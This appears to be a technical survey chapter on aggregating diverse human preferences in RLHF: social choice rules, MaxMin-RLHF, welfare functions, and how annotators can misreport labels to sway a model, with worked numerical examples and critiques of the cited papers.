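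*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how learning separate rewards can help. Half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pair splits the population 50–50, so a pooled reward scores all three equally, and a policy trained on it may choose A, which half the people value at 0. Separate rewards show that B is the only response nobody values at 0. But the developer also needs a rule that uses this information, because averaging the separate rewards gives every response ½, the same tie as pooling.

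### Why these rules use numbers instead of rankings

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that rankings alone don't contain enough information for a fully satisfactory rule. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two.
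- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists the theorem among classical results showing that many desirable properties are incompatible. Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, and Borda's rule breaks the second condition.

Averaging rewards meets all three conditions, because the average rewards for X and Y don't depend on any other response. This is possible because rewards also measure how strongly people feel. Park and colleagues say that economists turned from rankings to numbers because of Arrow's theorem. However, the numbers have to be comparable between people. The economist Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility returns if each person's numbers can be shifted and rescaled separately without affecting the outcome.

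### A family of rules between the minimum and the maximum

Park and colleagues combine the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ that $N$ people get from a response with the formula

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

which becomes the ordinary average at $\alpha = 0$. A very negative $\alpha$ gives the lowest reward, and a very large one gives the highest.

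Suppose response A gives three people rewards of 3, 3 and −3, and response B gives each of them 0.8.

| $\alpha$ | −∞ | −1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | −3 | −1.91 | 1 | 2.60 | 3 |
| Score of B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average favours A, but the choice switches to B at $\alpha \approx -0.05$. For $\alpha$ near zero, the score is roughly the average plus $\alpha/2$ times the variance. A's variance is 8, so its score is about $1 + 4\alpha$, which falls to 0.8 at $\alpha = -0.05$. The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on the units of reward. If all the rewards were twice as large, the choice would switch at about $-0.025$.

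Park and colleagues say the family satisfies six axioms. Raising anyone's reward should raise the score, people's identities shouldn't matter, and small changes in reward should have small effects. People who get the same reward from two responses shouldn't affect which one scores higher, and neither should adding a constant to the rewards. Finally, narrowing the gap between two people's rewards without changing their total should be an improvement (the Pigou–Dalton principle).

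Only negative values of $\alpha$ satisfy the last axiom. Replacing rewards of 0 and 2 with rewards of 1 and 1 raises the score from 0.57 to 1 at $\alpha = -1$, leaves it unchanged at $\alpha = 0$, and lowers it from 1.43 to 1 at $\alpha = 1$. With any positive $\alpha$, an unequal split scores higher than an equal split of the same total. At the other extreme, the pure minimum fails the first axiom, because gains to anyone but the worst-off person leave the score unchanged.

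Park and colleagues also state the axiom about constants too broadly. They allow a separate constant for each person, but every member of the family except the average satisfies the axiom only if everyone gets the same constant. The earlier example of experts and beginners showed how separate constants can change which option is chosen under the minimum.

### When rewards have no common zero or unit

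Comparisons don't determine these constants or the units of reward. If two people have the same utilities but one person's choices are twice as sensitive to differences in utility, that person's fitted rewards are twice as large.

We can compare different rules by changing that example slightly, so that the detailed answer is worth 3 to experts and 0.4 to beginners. The brief answer is still worth 1 to experts and 1.5 to beginners, and the current model's answer is worth 0 to both groups. The two groups count equally, and the developer has to pick one of the two new answers for everyone.

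| Rule | Original rewards | Beginners' rewards all raised by 5 | Beginners' rewards all tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Detailed | Detailed | Brief |
| Highest minimum | Brief | Detailed | Detailed |
| Highest product (Nash welfare) | Brief | Detailed | Brief |
| Highest product of gains over the current model (Nash bargaining) | Brief | Brief | Brief |
| Smallest maximum regret | Detailed | Detailed | Brief |

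Adding a constant to one group's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change how that group ranks answers. Addition also leaves the average's choice of policy unchanged, but multiplication can change it, while the reverse is true of Nash welfare. Zhong and colleagues use Nash welfare as their main example because a group gains no influence from having its rewards on a larger scale. They add the same constant to all rewards to keep them positive. Comparisons can't determine that constant, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it can change which policy wins. In the example, adding 5 to both groups' rewards gives products of 43.2 for the detailed answer and 39 for the brief one, so the choice switches to the detailed answer. With a very large constant, Nash welfare makes nearly the same choices as the average.

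Nash bargaining, which they describe as an alternative, measures each person's gain over a fallback option and multiplies the gains. The constants cancel and the units don't matter, but the result depends on the fallback. If the current model's answer were the fallback and worth −2 to beginners, the detailed answer would win by $3 \times 2.4 = 7.2$ to $1 \times 3.5 = 3.5$, although beginners like it less. The rule gives less weight to the preferences of people whom the current model already serves badly, because even their second choice is a large gain.

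### Minimising the largest regret

The last rule in the table comes from Chidambaram and colleagues, who define a group's regret as its loss relative to its own best policy. In the example, beginners have a regret of 1.1 under the detailed answer and experts have a regret of 2 under the brief one, so the rule picks the detailed answer. The rule still requires the groups' regrets to be in comparable units.

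Regret also depends on options that nobody will receive. Suppose someone writes a third answer, worth 4 to beginners and 0 to experts. The largest regret is now 3.6 for the detailed answer, 2.5 for the brief one and 3 for the new one. The choice moves from the detailed answer to the brief one, even though no one's opinion of either has changed. Nash bargaining has a similar weakness because its choice depends on the fallback. Both rules avoid arbitrary constants by giving up Arrow's second condition.

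The algorithm starts from the group models that expectation–maximisation found and gives all groups equal weight. It trains a shared model with DPO for a few batches, giving more weight to comparisons from annotators who probably belong to heavily weighted groups. It then measures each group's regret, raises the weights of groups with high regret, and repeats.

On simulated survey respondents from four countries, the method's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for one ordinary DPO model and 3.54 for a uniform mix of the group models. On simulated personalities, it was 3.44, which is 17% lower than ordinary DPO's 4.14 and 45% lower than the uniform mix's 6.26. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the method as almost halving regret on the personality data, which is true only in comparison with the uniform mix. The personality results cover the four inferred groups instead of the three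 true types, so a low regret doesn't guarantee that the model served every true type well.

### MaxMin-RLHF

An early and influential proposal was to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. They define a group's alignment gap as how much worse it does under the pooled policy than under a policy trained for it alone. Their theorem says that group $u$'s gap is at least

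$$C\sum_{g} q_g\,\text{TV}(p_u, p_g),$$

where $q_g$ is the share of group $g$, $C$ is a positive constant, and TV is the total variation distance. For a single pair of responses, that distance is just the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing the first response.

The theorem can't be right for every group when there are more than two. Suppose three equal groups choose A over B 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The pooled share is 50%, so the pooled reward fits the middle group perfectly and that group's gap is zero, but the formula gives a positive gap. The argument works for two groups with different preferences, because the pooled share then lies strictly between theirs. But any single policy leaves some group worse off than its own policy would, and MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single policy, so the result supports personalisation as much as it supports the MaxMin rule.

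The method first sorts annotators into groups by their choices and fits a reward to each group. It then trains one policy to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and trains towards that group's reward.

MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum of the groups' average rewards over prompts and responses, whereas Park and colleagues combine rewards separately for each response. Suppose response X is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, and response Y is the reverse. Scored separately, both responses have a minimum of 0. A policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF can give each response half the time, so that both groups average ½. It can also favour one group on some prompts and make up for it on others.

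The experiments used very old models. In the first experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2 trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin version wrote short, positive ones. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

The second experiment used Tulu2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and simulated the annotators with GPT-4. When two groups with different preferences were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% and 42%. The trained language models answered 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared their answers with the untrained model's. Each cell gives the win rate for the larger group, then for the smaller one.

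| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% / 45% | 56% / 52% | 58% / 60% |
| Second | 54% / 46% | 54% / 54% | 55% / 56% |
| Third | 56% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 58% / 56% |

Chakraborty and colleagues report that MaxMin raised minority win rates by over 33% without harming the majority. That figure matches the relative gain for the first pair, from 45% to 60%, but the relative gains for the other two pairs were 22% and 23%. The MaxMin model also seems to have learned from groups of equal size. If so, the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, and the gains shrink to between 2 and 8 percentage points. Each win rate is based on only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points.

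Later work has kept the aim of protecting groups but looked for ways that are less extreme or need less computation. One approach is to minimise regret. Another uses distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst case among a set of possible populations. Chakraborty and colleagues note the connection to their own method, MaxMin-RLHF, which allows for any mix of the groups, including one made up entirely of the unhappiest group. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies robust optimisation to DPO to handle preferences that differ between regions and change over time. Zhong and colleagues also point to newer methods that reduce the computation needed to optimise nonlinear welfare functions, and to one that combines policies already trained for different preferences.

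### How a tiny group can decide for everyone

The MaxMin objective doesn't depend on group sizes. Suppose answer A is worth 10 to 99% of people and 0.9 to the other 1%, while answer B is worth 2 to the first group and 1 to the second. MaxMin selects B, so 99% of people each lose 8 units and the other 1% each gain 0.1.

Park and colleagues' formula gives every person equal weight, so a moderately negative $\alpha$ avoids this. At $\alpha = -1$, A scores 5.5 and B scores 2.0. B scores higher only when $\alpha$ is below about −5. A developer who knows roughly how common each group is could also use a limited form of robust optimisation. If the small group makes up at most 5% of users, A's worst-case average is 9.5 and B's is 1.95.

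Estimation errors make the problem worse. Suppose ten groups each have a true reward of 1, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest estimate will average about 0.2, so training will try to help a group that is no worse off than the others. Small groups usually have the least data and the largest errors, so they are the most likely to look worst off by mistake.

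A cautious algorithm can add to this bias. To guard against errors, Park et al. and Zhong et al. both judge a policy by the least favourable rewards that fit the data. Under a minimum rule, the group with the least data can then look worst off only because its range of plausible rewards extends lowest.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Zhong and colleagues bound how much welfare is lost when rewards are estimated from limited data. The square of this loss is at most of order $k^2/n + dk^2/(Nn)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, as it was for personal rewards with linear features. The bound is the same for the average, Nash welfare and the minimum, so in this theory, choosing a fairer rule doesn't slow down learning. But the theorem requires $n$, the number of comparisons from each party, to be much larger than $d$, the number of values used to represent a response. If a language model represents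 each response by 4,096 numbers, every party needs far more than 4,096 comparisons, which is realistic for a large group but not for a person who answers 20 questions.

They also prove that the policy chosen by Nash welfare is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy could raise one party's reward by more than a small fraction without lowering another's. The bound on that fraction grows in proportion to the number of parties, so the guarantee is weak when there are thousands.

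In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, Zhong and colleagues' method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare as the amount of data grew. A policy trained on a pooled reward stayed well short of it, even when every party's data had equal weight. The policy trained for Nash welfare also beat the pooled one on both average and lowest reward. The simulation had only three prompts and nine responses, and a single reward couldn't represent the parties' preferences.

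Park and colleagues extend their upper and lower bounds for personal rewards to their own family of rules. The upper bound for these rules includes a multiplier that depends on $\alpha$.

However, their proof of the upper bound works only for the average. It assumes that a small error in the gap between two rewards causes a small error in the gap between their exponentials. Going from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 are equal steps in reward, but $e^r$ rises by 0.63 in the first and 1.72 in the second. The multiplier in the proof is therefore infinite unless $\alpha = 0$. Comparisons only identify gaps between rewards, but the other rules in the family also depend on the rewards' levels. A guarantee for those rules therefore needs an assumption that fixes the levels. Zhong and colleagues fix them by assuming known features and the same constant for everyone.

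### Pooling stated probabilities

Park and colleagues also propose asking people for more than a choice. Each person spreads 100% over the possible answers to show how much they favour each one. If person $i$ gives answer $a$ the probability $P_i(a)$, the pooled opinion is

$$P_\alpha(a) \;\propto\; \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(a)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and at $\alpha = 0$ it becomes the geometric mean.

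The DPO variant takes two answers to each prompt and pools people's probabilities of choosing each one. It then draws a winner at random using the pooled probabilities and trains on it as if one annotator had chosen it. At $\alpha = 1$, this changes little because the pooled probability is the average of people's probabilities, so the drawn winners follow the same distribution as ordinary pooled votes.

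Park and colleagues state that pooling opinions is equivalent to combining rewards with the same $\alpha$, if people's probabilities follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to several options. In that model,

$$P_i(a) = \frac{e^{r_i(a)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{a'} e^{r_i(a')},$$

so $P_i(a)^\alpha = Z_i^{-\alpha}\,e^{\alpha r_i(a)}$. Compared with combining rewards, pooling opinions gives person $i$ an extra weight of $Z_i^{-\alpha}$. The proof sets the normalising constants equal for everyone, on the grounds that all rewards have a common bound, but a common bound doesn't make them equal.

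Suppose one person gets a reward of 3 from answer X and 0 from Y, while two others get 0 from X and 1.5 from Y. Everyone's lowest reward is 0, but $Z_i$ is 21.1 for the first person and 5.5 for each of the others. The three people's stated probabilities for X are 95%, 18% and 18%.

| $\alpha$ | Probability of X from combined rewards | Probability of X from pooled opinions |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 41% | 66% |
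| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 44% |

The two methods favour opposite answers at both $\alpha = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$. They agree at $\alpha = 0$ because the constants then multiply every answer by the same factor and cancel.

That case is also the most useful, because the geometric mean averages people's log-odds, which in this model are their reward gaps, so DPO on the pooled opinions learns the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* applies the usual formula for the best policy to this average reward. The result is the geometric mean of each person's best policy, rescaled to sum to one. Anonymous choices can't identify this policy in general, but stated probabilities can, because each one shows how strong a preference is.

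This works only if people can report such probabilities accurately. Moving from 95% to 99% changes the log-odds as much as moving from 50% to 84%, and few people are likely to treat the two steps as equal. Park and colleagues didn't test the variant. Their examples of aggregation combine scores for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, not the rewards of different people. The geometric mean also lets any participant veto an answer by giving it a probability of 0%, which makes the pooled probability zero whatever the others report.

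## Annotators who misreport to sway the result

All the rules described so far treat people's answers as truthful. But an annotator who knows how a developer will combine the answers can sometimes get a model they like better by answering falsely. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a well-known weakness of Borda's rule, which a pooled reward follows when it can score each response independently.

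In the short-story example, 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B comes first, with a Borda score of 0.7 to A's 0.6. Members of the majority can put A first by choosing C when asked to compare B and C, even though they prefer B. If a share $q$ of all annotators does this, B's score falls to $0.7 - q/2$, so A comes first once $q$ exceeds 20%, or a third of the majority. Among 40 annotators, roughly the number who worked on InstructGPT, nine liars would be enough. Their lie cannot make C win, because C's score would reach only 0.5 even if the whole majority lied.

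Few rules avoid this problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that if a voting rule involves no chance, can produce at least three outcomes and never rewards lying, then the same person always gets their favourite outcome.

### Exaggeration under averages and minimums

Learning a separate reward for each person doesn't help prevent misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators, one who values only frankness and one who values only encouragement. A mixed answer scores ½ on both qualities, while a blunt one scores ¾ on frankness and 0 on encouragement. The mixed answer has the higher total reward, 1 compared with ¾, but it gives the first annotator ½ when the blunt answer would give ¾.

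Now suppose the first annotator labels as if they disliked encouragement as much as they like frankness. The mixed answer then seems to be worth nothing to them, so its total falls to ½ and the blunt answer wins. The first annotator's true reward rises from ½ to ¾. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the second annotator values both qualities equally.

One annotator who lies can do far more damage than this. In a variant of another of their examples, 100 people care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.01, and one person cares only about humour. The first answer scores 10 on accuracy. The second scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on humour and 10.1 for its use of bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the humour lover pretends to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, the second answer wins by 10.1 to 10, and the true total reward drops from 10 to 0.1.

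This works because the liar can claim to care as much as the other 100 people combined. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would prevent this, but not the lie about encouragement.

### Charging annotators for their influence

Park and colleagues describe a similar problem when people state probabilities instead of choosing. Suppose one annotator favours the first of two answers by 0.6 to 0.4, and everyone else favours the second by 0.8 to 0.2. The developer pools the opinions by taking the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescaling. Here the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to (1/3, 2/3). If the first annotator instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to (0.6, 0.4), that annotator's true opinion, however many people disagree.

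The others can respond by misreporting too. If one of them reports a probability of 1/30 for the first answer, the pool moves to (0.2, 0.8), the result their group wanted. The first annotator can then exaggerate further, and the others can respond again.

Their remedy is based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges people for the harm their reports do to others. Let $P_i$ be person $i$'s reported opinion and $d$ a measure of distance between opinions. The pooled opinion $p^*$ minimises the total distance to the reports, and person $i$ pays $c_i$:

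$$p^*=\arg\min_p\sum_i d(P_i,p),\qquad c_i=\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,p^*)-\min_p\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,p).$$

Person $i$ is charged the others' total distance from the pooled opinion, minus what that total would have been if the developer had ignored person $i$. The charge is therefore zero for anyone whose report does not change the pooled opinion.

To see why honesty is optimal, let $p_i$ be the person's true opinion. Their total cost is $d(p_i,p^*)+c_i$, or

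$$d(p_i,p^*)+\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,p^*)-\text{a term that person } i \text{ cannot affect}.$$

The first two parts add up to the total distance, calculated with this person's true opinion. If they report truthfully, the developer minimises exactly that sum. Any other report makes the developer minimise a different sum, so misreporting can't lower the person's cost.

For example, suppose one annotator gives the first answer a probability of 60% and two others give it 20%. If distance is the squared difference in this probability, the pooled opinion is the average. The first annotator's options include:

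| Report | Pooled probability | Distance from true opinion | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (true) | 33% | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 100% | 47% | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |

Exaggerating brings the pool closer to the annotator's opinion, but the charge rises by more than they gain.

Developers would find this hard to use because they would have to charge annotators, whom they normally pay. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could charge them through taxes, or a company through personalised negative payments. An honest dissenter would also pay more than people in the majority. In the example, the first annotator pays four times as much as each of the others.

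The developer must also know how much people care about the result compared with money. If the first annotator cared ten times as much as assumed, they would lose 0.75 by reporting honestly and only 0.32 by reporting 100%. The developer also needs the right form of distance. Park and colleagues show that each pooling rule in their family minimises the total of a particular distance. The parameter $\alpha$, which sets how much weight the least satisfied people get, therefore also has to describe how people's dissatisfaction grows with distance, so it can't be chosen on grounds of fairness alone.

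Finally, the proof covers only one person lying alone, not two lying together. Suppose the honest reports would be 60% from two annotators and 20% from a third. If everyone is honest, each of the first two has a total cost of 0.027. If both report 80% instead, the pool moves to exactly 60% and each one's total cost falls to 0.020, because each one's charge depends on the other's false report.

### Taking the median of separately fitted rewards

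Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications and look for a rule that works without them. They first show that, with $N$ annotators and no restriction on preferences, any method under which annotators never gain by lying can end up with as little as $1/N$ of the best possible average reward.

Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. A rule that always follows one annotator picks an answer worth 0.01 on average, while the compromise is worth 0.99. Choosing that annotator at random gives the same result.

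They get around this limit by assuming that policies can vary every feature independently, so that a model can be frank to any degree without becoming less encouraging. The developer fits a reward to each annotator separately and takes the median weight on each feature. Suppose five people's weights on frankness are −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The median is 0.5 and the average is 0.3. If the last person exaggerates their weight to 100, the average rises to 20.1 but the median doesn't move. That person could lower the median by pretending to dislike frankness, but they want it higher.

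When the features are independent, the best policy makes the model as frank as possible if the median weight is positive and as tactful as possible if it is negative. Only the median's sign matters, so no annotator gains by lying if the developer knows the reported weights exactly.

The assumption matters because annotators can gain by exaggerating when features trade off. In the earlier example of the mixed and blunt answers, suppose three annotators have weights on frankness and encouragement of (1, 0.4), (2, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.6). The median weights are 1 and 0.6, so the mixed answer scores 0.80 and the blunt answer 0.75. The first annotator prefers the blunt answer. If they report a weight of 2 on frankness, the median for frankness rises to 2, and the blunt answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3.

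Language models' features are unlikely to be independent. The median also depends on which features the developer uses, so two sets that describe everyone's rewards equally well can produce different medians.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from comparisons. The full method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, allows for estimation errors by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data. Annotators still have some incentive to lie. For example, someone who slightly prefers frankness might get a negative fitted weight by chance, and exaggerating makes this less likely. The gain from lying is at most of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per person, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when person $i$'s comparisons cover the possible policies less well. Collecting four times as many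 comparisons per person halves this bound.

If everyone is honest, the stated bound on the loss of average reward has the form

$$C\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}+\kappa^* N\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms, where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using medians instead of averages, and the second comes from estimation error. More annotators shrink the first but increase the second. If $\kappa^*$ is 1, the two are equal when $n = N^3$, which means a million comparisons from each of 100 annotators. The median annotator in Community Alignment judged 67 sets of responses.

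The first term is also too optimistic. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as annotators are added, which is true for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of 0.1 on frankness and 40% have a weight of −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, however many people take part. The median rule makes the model as frank as possible, although people would be better off on average with the most tactful model.

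### Letting a random person decide

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies truthful rules when everyone's preferences are linear in the same features. It assumes the reports reveal exactly how much weight people put on each feature, which leaves out estimation errors. Each time someone uses the model, it chooses between two responses, and a person's welfare is their average gain compared with choosing by coin flip.

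They adapt a general test from economics. A rule is truthful exactly when other people's reports alone determine which outcomes each person can get, and the rule picks that person's favourite among them. The median of the five weights on frankness passes this test. With the other four reports fixed at −1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the person with a weight of 0.8 can only move the median between 0.2 and 0.5, and reporting honestly gives them 0.5, the closest available value to 0.8.

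Under one family of rules, people can't gain by misreporting. These rules hold a separate vote on each pair of responses, and each person's fitted reward determines their vote. The vote can be decided by simple majority or by any other rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely. The main example is a random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and answers as that person would. A person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then lying can only make the answer worse for them. The developer has to fix in advance each person's chance of being drawn.

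The developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. If 70 people in 100 want a frank answer to a prompt and 30 want a tactful one, a model that is frank 70% of the time has the same effect as drawing a person by lottery. In general, the single model matches the lottery's average effect over all prompts. To find that model, the developer needs to know which choices it will face.

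This comes at the expense of average welfare. Suppose everyone feels equally strongly and people split 80–20. Always following the majority gives an average gain over a coin flip of 0.3 units, while a random dictatorship gives 0.18, a loss of 40%. On real choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues found losses of between 16% and 42% relative to the policy with the highest average welfare:

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority |
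|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83% |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 80% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 76% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 71% |

The majority's share is converted here from the reported margin. In theory, the loss has no upper limit, because a majority with weak preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones. But a random dictatorship still gives the minority some influence. In the lopsided example above, it would give tactful answers 40% of the time, while the median rule would never give them.

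Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that annotators who make no errors cannot gain by lying in ordinary pooled RLHF. Such annotators do gain in the Borda example because the model uses the reward differently there. In the proof, a reward gap that implies a 70% preference for a response makes the model choose it 70% of the time. Annotators who falsely favour C over B would then see C more often when the model chooses between those two, and they would lose at least as much from this as they gain elsewhere. Ordinary policy training instead concentrates on the highest-scoring response, so the annotators who lie get A and hardly ever see C.

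Even in their analysis, annotators can gain influence by exaggerating when choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers frank answers by 1 unit would choose them 73% of the time. Choosing them every time gives that person more influence, and exaggerating more never works against them. But an annotator who always chooses frank answers may just be careful. Kleine Buening and colleagues define lying as labelling according to false weights, partly to avoid confusing manipulation with the correction of random errors. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell whether an annotator is manipulating the result or being careful.

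### Strategic, careless and malicious labels

These papers show that annotators can gain by lying, but not that they do. Park and colleagues mention that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the overall rating towards their own view. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport to reinforce narratives they favour. Both are illustrations, and neither paper measures how often people misreport. Extreme ratings alone would be weak evidence of lying, since people also differ in how they use a rating scale.

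The motive to misreport probably varies a lot. A contractor who may never use the finished model, and whose labels are a tiny part of the dataset, has little reason to work out which false labels would shift the result in their favour. An organised group taking part in a public consultation on a model's political answers has much more reason. Someone training a purely personal reward has almost none, because nobody else's labels affect it.

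Strategic annotators also need different remedies from careless or malicious ones. Carelessness produces errors that extra labels can average out. A malicious annotator wants to damage the model, so making honesty the best way to get a good model won't change their behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on such attacks, in which researchers typically assume that someone has corrupted a fraction of the comparisons and try to limit the effect. A random dictatorship limits the effect crudely. If one of 100 equally weighted annotators is malicious, that person decides 1% of the answers.

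An experiment could measure strategic misreporting directly. Researchers would tell a random half of the annotators how their labels will affect a model they will later use, and the other half that their labels won't affect it. Careless and malicious annotators should be about equally common in both halves. If the first half more often chose responses like C over close rivals of their favourites, strategic misreporting would be the likely reason.
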